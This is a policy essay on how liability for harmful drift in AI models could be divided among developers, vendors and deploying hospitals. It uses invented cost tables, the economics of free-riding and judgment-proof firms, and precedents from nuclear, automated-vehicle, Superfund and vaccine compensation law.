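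The models' assumptions about enforcement fit liability law less well. Laufer and colleagues assume strict penalties for any product below the standard, and Tsoy assumes effective audits and large enough fines. A court usually sees a firm's safety work only after someone has been hurt, has sued and has obtained the records, and many victims never reach that stage. In Tsoy's formula with β at 1, the total amount of safety training firms aim for rises with the square root of the accident costs they face. If they paid only a quarter of those costs, they would aim for a total of 50 examples instead of 100.

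Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers smaller errors that become steadily rarer as a firm adds training data. These may include an assistant giving a patient bad advice, but not an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. Tsoy's framework also assumes that extra training never makes a model less safe, which is optimistic even for smaller errors because fine-tuning on bad data can cause emergent misalignment.

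Predictions about drift also depend heavily on whether one firm's safety work helps other firms. Tsoy's model assumes it does not, while *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that when one deployer checks its AI, others benefit from the resulting tools, legal precedents and shared knowledge. In the latter model, each deployer pays the full cost of its own checks but receives only a small part of the benefit, so deployers check too little whenever liability is imperfect. If they face almost no liability, they stop checking.

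Which assumption is better depends on the type of work. Training an assistant on one hospital's messages mostly helps that hospital, but discovering that an update has made the model too reassuring could help every hospital that uses it, if the hospital that finds the problem tells the others. Hospitals are therefore likely to do too little checking for such problems, even if competition makes them spend heavily on their own products.

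### No direct tests so far

No published study appears to have tested either model's predictions on real companies. Laufer and colleagues use a model because they consider an empirical assessment of each regulatory option "prohibitive." They leave open how competition among vendors would affect backfiring.

*AI Supply Chains* (2025) is relevant to the assumptions behind these economic models. It combines mathematical results with experiments on how an upstream developer's choices affect the AI models that others build. When the upstream model met certain definitions of fairness, downstream models faced a different trade-off between fairness and performance, even if their builders defined fairness differently. This supports the idea that a developer's choices affect what a vendor can achieve. It also suggests that a vendor may not always be able to make up for whatever safety the developer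 leaves out, although the economic models assume it can.

Cen and colleagues' map of the AI industry shows who supplies whom, but not how much anyone spends on safety. It could still help researchers choose realistic numbers of developers and customers in economic models. Tsoy argues that the number of developers wouldn't matter much, since competition among them would lower their fees without changing how much they invest.

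A direct test would compare developers' safety work before and after a rule took effect for the companies that use their models. The EU's timetable may allow this, because the AI Act's duties for developers began well before those for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending, which start in December 2027. If developers then tested less for hiring and lending but no less for unregulated uses, that would be evidence of the free-riding that Laufer and colleagues describe. Researchers would need data on how much developers test for each use, which developers rarely publish.

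## Which allocation makes each party detect and correct drift?

Liability can prevent harm from drift only if the firms that could catch or reverse a change find doing so cheaper than paying for the injuries. In a chain of vendors, each firm may hope that another will do the work. A weak safety standard can backfire for the same reason. Legal scholars and economists have studied this problem in accident law for more than fifty years. Their theories predict whether a rule would make each firm more or less careful, but not how much it would change a real AI developer's behavior.

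Guido Calabresi argued that a loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider," the party that could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) turned this idea into a test for strict liability. A judge would decide only which party was in the best position to compare costs and harms and act on the result, instead of applying Learned Hand's formula. This would suit drift in one respect, since no judge would have to say how many test messages are enough. But the test usually picks one party, and controlling drift may cost least when two firms each do part of the work.

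### A developer, a deployer and one loss

In an invented example, a developer supplies a model directly to a deployer. Each year there is a 10 percent chance that the model drifts and causes a $1 million injury. The developer can test its updates for $20,000 a year, and the deployer can monitor the model's replies for $15,000. The table shows how each precaution changes the chance of injury and the total expected cost, which is the cost of the precautions plus $1 million times the chance of injury.

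| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Chance of injury | Expected harm | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Developer tests | $20,000 | 4% | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Deployer monitors | $15,000 | 5% | $50,000 | $65,000 |
| Both | $35,000 | 2% | $20,000 | $55,000 |

Using both precautions gives the lowest total cost. But suppose the firms don't bargain and each minimizes its own costs. If only the deployer is liable, it monitors, because $15,000 of monitoring saves it $50,000 in expected damages. The developer doesn't test, because it pays nothing for injuries, and the total is $65,000. If only the developer is liable, it tests and the deployer doesn't monitor, for a total of $60,000. The developer is therefore the cheapest cost avoider, but putting the whole loss on it still costs $5,000 a year more than using both precautions.

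A 50/50 split does no better. If the deployer already monitors, testing would cost the developer $20,000 and reduce the expected harm by $30,000, but the developer would save only $15,000 of that. If the developer already tests, monitoring would cost the deployer $15,000 and reduce the expected harm by $20,000, but the deployer would save only $10,000. So one firm takes care and the other relies on it. If each firm wrongly expects the other to act, neither takes care.

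No percentage split of the loss would get the developer to test and the deployer to monitor at the same time. If the deployer was monitoring, the developer would test only if it bore at least two-thirds of the loss. If the developer was testing, the deployer would monitor only if it bore at least three-quarters. Those shares add up to about 142 percent.

This is a small case of the free-rider problem that Holmstrom analyzed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). If team members' shares depend only on the joint result and add up to exactly that result, the members can't all have full incentives to make an effort. Holmstrom's solution is a scheme that "does not balance the budget," so the members together can lose more than the harm they caused. In the example, the deployer could pay the victim $1 million while the developer paid a $1 million fine to the state. Both firms would then take care.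 But they would also have a strong reason to settle quietly with the victim before the state found out, since a $1 million injury would cost them $2 million.

Rasmusen (1987) argues in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* that such schemes become less reliable when the members dislike risk. Rasmusen found that a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member after a bad result, can work in more situations than any other budget-balancing contract, though a court would probably not order one.

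### Recourse that depends on conduct

Courts can take a more practical approach by considering what each firm did as well as what happened. The economist Steven Shavell studied accidents that an injurer and a victim can each help prevent. Herbosch cites this work for the point that a rule that considers both parties' carelessness can lead both to take the right amount of care. The same reasoning applies to two firms.

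Suppose the deployer must pay the victim but can recover the full $1 million from the developer if the developer skipped testing. A developer that skips testing expects to pay at least $50,000 a year, so it spends the $20,000 on testing. The deployer then can't recover anything from the developer, so it has good reason to monitor. The total cost is $55,000, of which the developer bears $20,000 and the deployer $35,000.

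The reverse rule, under which the developer pays the victim and recovers from a deployer that failed to monitor, works equally well in the example. So we can't tell from the numbers alone which firm should bear the loss when both have been careful. Whichever firm bears that loss has a reason to look for precautions that no court would think to require, and courts probably know less about testing a foundation model than about reading a sample of replies. This favors leaving the loss with the developer. But the hospital is much easier for a patient to find than the developer, so a law could make the hospital pay first and let it recover everything from the developer unless it had failed to monitor.

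A low cap on recourse undoes these results. Suppose the deployer again pays first, but its contract limits recourse against a developer that skipped testing to $100,000, twice what the hospital's vendor could recover from its developer under a cap of one year's fees. With the deployer monitoring, a developer that skips testing saves $15,000 and expects to pay only 5 percent of $100,000, or $5,000, so it has no financial reason to test. The deployer's expected cost rises from $35,000 to $60,000, and the total returns to $65,000.

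The break-even cap is $400,000, because a 5 percent chance of an injury times $400,000 equals the $20,000 cost of testing. The developer saves money by testing only if the cap is higher than that. The break-even cap depends on the cost of testing and the chance of an injury, which have little to do with a year's fees.

The firms could bargain around a low cap. Testing would save the deployer $25,000 and cost the developer only $15,000 more than it now expects to pay, so both would be better off if the deployer paid the developer $20,000 to test. Sykes (1984), in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability*, concluded that if firms can negotiate and enforce such terms cheaply, making a principal liable for its agent is almost always efficient, or at least no worse than making only the agent liable. Sykes uses "agent" broadly enough to include contractors. If bargaining is expensive, the answer depends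 on several factors, including whether the agent can pay and whether the principal can observe how careful the agent is.

A hospital that buys access to a large developer's model can observe little and may never get to negotiate. Herbosch is also skeptical of relying on the Coase theorem, which predicts that parties who can bargain freely will reach an efficient result whoever is liable. Experiments have not adequately confirmed the theorem, and AI's unpredictability makes it harder for each side to know what it is bargaining over.

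### A firm that cannot pay

A firm with few assets behaves much like one whose liability is capped. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, because they have nothing more to lose. People in this position can take too little care and start risky activities that they would avoid if they had to pay in full.

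Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose that in the invented example only the developer is liable and the deployer doesn't monitor. Under strict liability, testing lowers the developer's chance of having to pay from 10 to 4 percent, so spending $20,000 on testing is worthwhile only if the developer has more than about $333,000 to lose. Under negligence, a developer that tests owes nothing, so testing lowers that chance from 10 percent to zero and is worthwhile if the developer has more than $200,000 to lose. A developer with $250,000 would therefore test under negligence but not under strict liability.

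Insurance doesn't automatically solve this. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. A poorly funded vendor may therefore rationally buy too little insurance to cover the harm it could cause, unless a customer or the law insists. An insurer that can see whether the vendor tests each update can lower the premium when the vendor does. If the insurer can't see this, the vendor pays the same premium either way and has less reason to test than it would without insurance.

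### When the deployer cannot see the testing

Recourse based on conduct works only if the deployer can prove what the developer did. Suppose there is no cap, but when the developer skips testing, the deployer can prove it only 30 percent of the time. The developer would then expect to pay $15,000 (30 percent of $50,000) and would save money by not testing. For testing to be worthwhile to the developer, the deployer's success rate must be at least 40 percent. A cap raises that threshold, and with a $400,000 cap the deployer would have to succeed every time.

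If nobody outside the developer can tell whether it tested, recourse can depend only on the injury. In general, as Sykes explains, a principal that can't observe care must either reward the absence of accidents or penalize accidents. For testing to be worth $20,000 to the developer in the example, the developer would have to pay about $667,000 after every injury, however careful it had been. The deployer would then bear only $333,000 of each loss, which is too little to make monitoring worthwhile. The firms are again sharing a single loss, and no division of it makes both take care.

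If a court accepts any large set of test results as proof of care, a developer can run thousands of easy questions and skip the few that matter to a hospital. The hospital's own saved messages are a partial safeguard, because it can run them through the new version. If that version fails to recognize an obvious emergency that the old one caught, the developer probably didn't test for it, tested inadequately or ignored the results.

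### Many small deployers

Recourse can also fail because each deployer has too little at stake. Suppose the same $1 million loss is split equally among 50 clinics instead of falling on one deployer, so each clinic would pay $20,000 if the model drifted. Testing is still worth $20,000 to society. But if a clinic could recover its loss only by proving that the developer had skipped testing, and the legal fees and expert evidence would cost $100,000, it would not try. The developer can foresee this and skip the tests, even though the clinics' contracts contain no cap.

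Monitoring also becomes too expensive for a clinic acting alone. Even if the developer did no testing, a clinic that spent $15,000 on monitoring would lower its own expected loss by at most $1,000. If all 50 clinics shared the same $15,000 service, each would pay $300. With the developer testing, the service would reduce the chance of injury from 4 to 2 percent and lower each clinic's expected loss by $400. Every clinic would benefit, but each would prefer the others to pay.

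An insurer that covers many of the clinics could solve both problems by paying for monitoring out of premiums and bringing one large claim against the developer after an injury. A law could instead make the developer pay first, so that no clinic had to bring a claim. Clinics would also not have to settle with patients before knowing whether they could recover anything.

### Why a liable firm may not look

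In the invented example, monitoring only prevents injuries. Monitoring can also uncover injuries that have already happened, and the firm that would have to pay for them may prefer not to know. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) identified this problem in corporate criminal law.

*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) extended the argument by separating preventive measures from policing measures. Preventive measures make wrongdoing harder or less profitable without affecting the chance that anyone discovers it. Policing measures, such as monitoring, investigation and reporting, increase that chance. Strict liability encourages firms to prevent wrongdoing, but it can discourage policing, because uncovering a wrong may increase what the firm has to pay. Holding a firm liable for breaching a duty to monitor or report avoids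 this effect.

The article concerns employees who deliberately break the law, although Arlen and Kraakman think their analysis extends to unintentional wrongs with some changes. Catching one employee may deter the others, while catching a drifted model mainly lets somebody correct it, but the effect on the firm's liability is much the same. Testing an update before release is prevention, whereas searching last month's logs for patients who received bad advice is policing and may produce a list of people with claims.

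In a second invented case, a nurse notices a strange reply from the assistant. A search of the logs would show that the assistant's replies had injured ten patients, each with a valid claim for $100,000. Only two of them would connect their injury with the assistant unless the hospital told them. The hospital would pay $1 million if it told all ten, and could expect to pay $200,000 if it said nothing. Even if it asked the vendor to change the prompt to protect future patients, it would save $800,000 by keeping quiet. The other eight patients would then get nothing, and other hospitals using the model would have no warning.

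Arlen and Kraakman favor what they call a composite regime for many kinds of misconduct. It sets high penalties and reduces them for firms that monitor, investigate and report. A firm that does all three would still owe the harm divided by the probability of detection. If one injury in five came to light, the hospital would owe $500,000 for each $100,000 injury that did. If it stayed silent, it would expect to pay $1 million for the two cases that surfaced, the same as if it had told all ten patients. An additional penalty for silence would make telling them cheaper.

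Van Loo's argument for a duty to monitor implies that the penalty would have to cover firms that never checked for drift, as well as firms that knew about it and said nothing. The penalty also can't be unlimited. Hamdani and Klement studied professional firms and showed that harsh penalties on a whole firm might discourage monitoring for misconduct inside it, contrary to the usual view that the threat of ruin makes firms vigilant.

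### Five allocations compared

Detecting drift, reporting it and correcting it are separate tasks, and a rule that encourages one may discourage another. The table gives the likely effects of five allocations, inferred from the theory because nobody has compared these rules in AI supply chains.

| Allocation | Detection | Disclosure | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm answers for the layer it controls | Weak if one firm makes the change and another sees its effects | Weak, because admitting a change may mean admitting liability | Strong, because the liable firm can usually undo the change |
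| All firms form a common enterprise | Weak, because each can rely on the others | Better within the chain than outside it | Mixed, because the firm that can fix the fault bears only part of the loss |
| Each firm must prove its share | Fairly strong, because records become valuable | Strong after a claim, weaker before one | Mixed |
| One firm bears the whole loss | Strong at that firm only | Good from the firms that are exempt | Strong only if the liable firm can change the model |
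| Firms that report and roll back promptly owe less | Strong only with a duty to monitor | Strong | Strong |

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) argues for liability by layer, tracing an AI system's output to human decisions at five layers, from choosing what the model should optimize to watching it after release. Each party's responsibility would depend on how specific its intentions were and how foreseeable the harm was. A developer doesn't choose a particular reply to a patient, but its training makes some kinds of reply more likely, much as the maker of a fair die chooses which rolls are possible without choosing any particular roll.

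This allocation matches liability to control, but it can leave the party best placed to notice drift with no reason to monitor for it. If an update caused the drift and the developer alone had to pay, the deployer in the first invented example would stop monitoring. Hilbert partly addresses this by placing a continuing duty of care on the last layer. A hospital that ignored a run of strange replies would share the responsibility even if it had no part in the update. With that duty, liability by layer starts to resemble recourse based on conduct.

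It also requires someone to work out which layer caused the harm. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a causal graph that maps how people, companies and AI systems interacted, to divide culpability among developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users. This could help a court organize the evidence, but it can't replace a missing log. An update and a prompt may also cause harm only in combination. Where the contributions can't be separated, Hilbert would fall back on joint and several liability.

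Common enterprise liability would spare the patient that inquiry. *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022) proposes holding physicians, hospitals and manufacturers of clinical AI strictly liable together. The proposal draws on the legal scholar David Vladeck's work on driverless cars and on Federal Trade Commission cases against companies that ran one business through "a maze of interrelated companies." The article argues that shared liability would give all of them a strong incentive to take care.

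Holmstrom's result casts doubt on that claim, because the members of the enterprise would still share one loss. A defender could reply that the members would have good reason to agree on who does what. In the first invented example, the two firms together save $5,000 a year by adding monitoring to testing, and a single well-run company would surely do both. But a hospital and a developer that have never negotiated are not much like a single company. Common liability would probably work best where the vendor and the hospital already plan the product together.

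Hilbert also suggests borrowing from Superfund, the US program for cleaning up polluted land, under which a company has to show that its share of the damage is limited. In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), for example, two railroads had leased land to a chemical distributor that polluted it. The trial judge multiplied the railroads' share of the land (19 percent) by the share of the time they had leased it out (45 percent) and the share of the contamination that came from chemicals used there (two-thirds). This gave about 6 percent, which the judge raised to 9 percent to allow for error. The Supreme Court upheld that figure.

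The effects of a prompt and an update on one reply are harder to divide than a piece of land. Still, the rule would help when others can't observe a developer's testing, since a developer that couldn't produce its test results would pay as if it had none. The main danger is that a careful hospital would lose because it couldn't prove anything about the inside of another firm's model. A court could avoid this by requiring each firm to prove only what it controls, such as the developer's tests or the hospital's monitoring. Firms might still keep only the records that help them, so courts would have to count an unexplained gap against the firm that should have kept the record.

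### Making one firm pay for everything

Under the main international treaties on nuclear liability, the operator of a nuclear plant is exclusively liable to victims, and it normally can't recover the loss from its suppliers unless a contract allows it. Under this arrangement, called channeling, victims know whom to claim from, and suppliers don't each need to insure against the same disaster. Channeling may also help investigators, because a supplier that faces no liability can speak more freely about what went wrong.

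Channeling liability to operators gives the exempt suppliers less reason to be careful. India tried to avoid this in 2010 by giving nuclear operators a right of recourse against suppliers of defective equipment. Foreign reactor makers were reluctant to sell there under that rule, and India dropped it in 2025. Defenders of channeling can answer that nuclear operators inspect what they buy and regulators check the suppliers' work, but neither safeguard is well developed for AI. A hospital that bore every loss still couldn't repair the model, and it would have less reason to read the model's replies if the developer bore every loss instead.

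Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses channeling more selectively. Each self-driving vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity," a company that answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives itself. The person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives itself. Under a separate 2018 act, the vehicle's insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The insurer may refuse to cover the owner's injuries if the owner knew about a safety-critical software update and failed to install it.

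The British system therefore makes different parties responsible for paying the victim, bearing the final loss and keeping the vehicle safe. The 2024 act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent more of them, not to assign blame. Under a similar system for the message assistant, the hospital's insurer would pay the patient, and a named company would answer to a regulator for the assistant's behavior after each update. This would be harder to run than the system for cars, because one model can serve thousands of products and no existing regulator approves them all.

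Channeling also doesn't remove the need for evidence, because an insurer that wants its money back still has to show which company was responsible. But the insurer is better placed to do this than a single hospital, since it may have seen the same fault in several claims and can spread the cost of investigating it.

### Rewarding reports and rollbacks

A discount for prompt reporting most directly addresses the hospital's temptation to stay silent. To qualify, a firm might have to monitor its product, warn the other firms in the chain within a few days of finding a serious change, and restore a safer version or switch the product off. US environmental and antitrust authorities have long promised to spare firms criminal charges in some cases if the firms report and correct their own violations. Arlen and Kraakman report that at least 18 states had some form of privilege for companies' environmental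 audits by the end of 1996. They thought that neither these privileges nor the federal sentencing rules gave firms the right incentives.

The discount should reduce a developer's penalty, not the victims' compensation. Otherwise, a careless developer could release a bad update, apologize quickly and leave the victims short. American aviation offers a precedent. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a safety rule and reports it to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the report doesn't cancel anyone's injury claim. Even with the discount, the firm should pay enough that testing is cheaper than releasing a bad update and apologizing.

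For this to work in the second invented case, the penalty for silence would have to exceed the $800,000 the hospital saves by not reporting. If only two of the ten injuries are discovered, the penalty would have to be more than $400,000 for each of those two, in addition to compensation. A small discount on an ordinary fine would hardly affect the hospital's decision. The penalty would also have to apply to the vendor and the developer, because a hospital's report is of limited use if the next firm doesn't act on it.

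American evidence law already gives developers some protection when they correct a model. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a victim generally can't use a later safety measure to prove negligence or a defect, and rolling back an update after an injury would probably count as such a measure. But a victim may use the rollback to prove that the developer controlled the model, if the developer disputes this. Many courts also decline to extend the rule to internal investigations, so restoring the old version may be safer for a developer than writing down why it did so. That would make drift harder to catch, because other firms need the explanation to check their own products. A reporting rule could protect a factual warning sent to customers while leaving the underlying logs and test results available to victims.

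Rollback shouldn't be automatic, either. The old version may have a security flaw or make more mistakes elsewhere, and a developer might restore it too readily if that were the only way to earn a discount. The rule could reward a firm for making the assistant safer by any reasonable means, including temporarily handing its work back to nurses.

### Harms too large to pay for

None of these allocations works well if the harm could exceed everything the liable firms own. Shavell's example is an electric company with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. It may build the plant, and spend too little on safety, because it can't lose more than it has.

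The same can happen with AI. Suppose a developer with $1 billion in assets has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster, and a $2 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would reduce the expected harm to society by $5 million. Under strict liability, it would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $500,000. Under negligence, where taking the precaution would free the developer from liability, the reduction would be only $1 million. The developer would skip the precaution under either rule.

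Compulsory insurance could in principle restore the incentive. If the developer had to insure the full $10 billion and the insurer could see the precaution, taking it would cut the fair premium from $10 million to $5 million. If the insurer couldn't see it, the premium would be the same whether or not the developer took it. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) likewise concludes that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't. An insurer that inspected once a year would miss most updates, as a one-time certificate would. Minimum asset requirements may keep out firms with few assets whose products would have been worth having.

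Hilbert mentions two kinds of collective fund as possible models. In one, the United States taxes each dose of certain vaccines to compensate people who may have been injured. About 60 percent of awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. This is a good way to pay victims when causation is uncertain, but it does little for prevention because a careful manufacturer pays the same tax per dose as a careless one.

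The nuclear industry's fund creates more pressure. If an accident at an American reactor uses up that plant's own insurance, the operators of all the other reactors can owe more than $150 million per reactor, so they have a direct interest in one another's safety. In 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, the operators set up an institute that inspects their plants. A fund for AI developers would need inspectors with similar access to each member's tests and updates, because otherwise a developer would pay for all its own precautions and share most of the benefit with its competitors.
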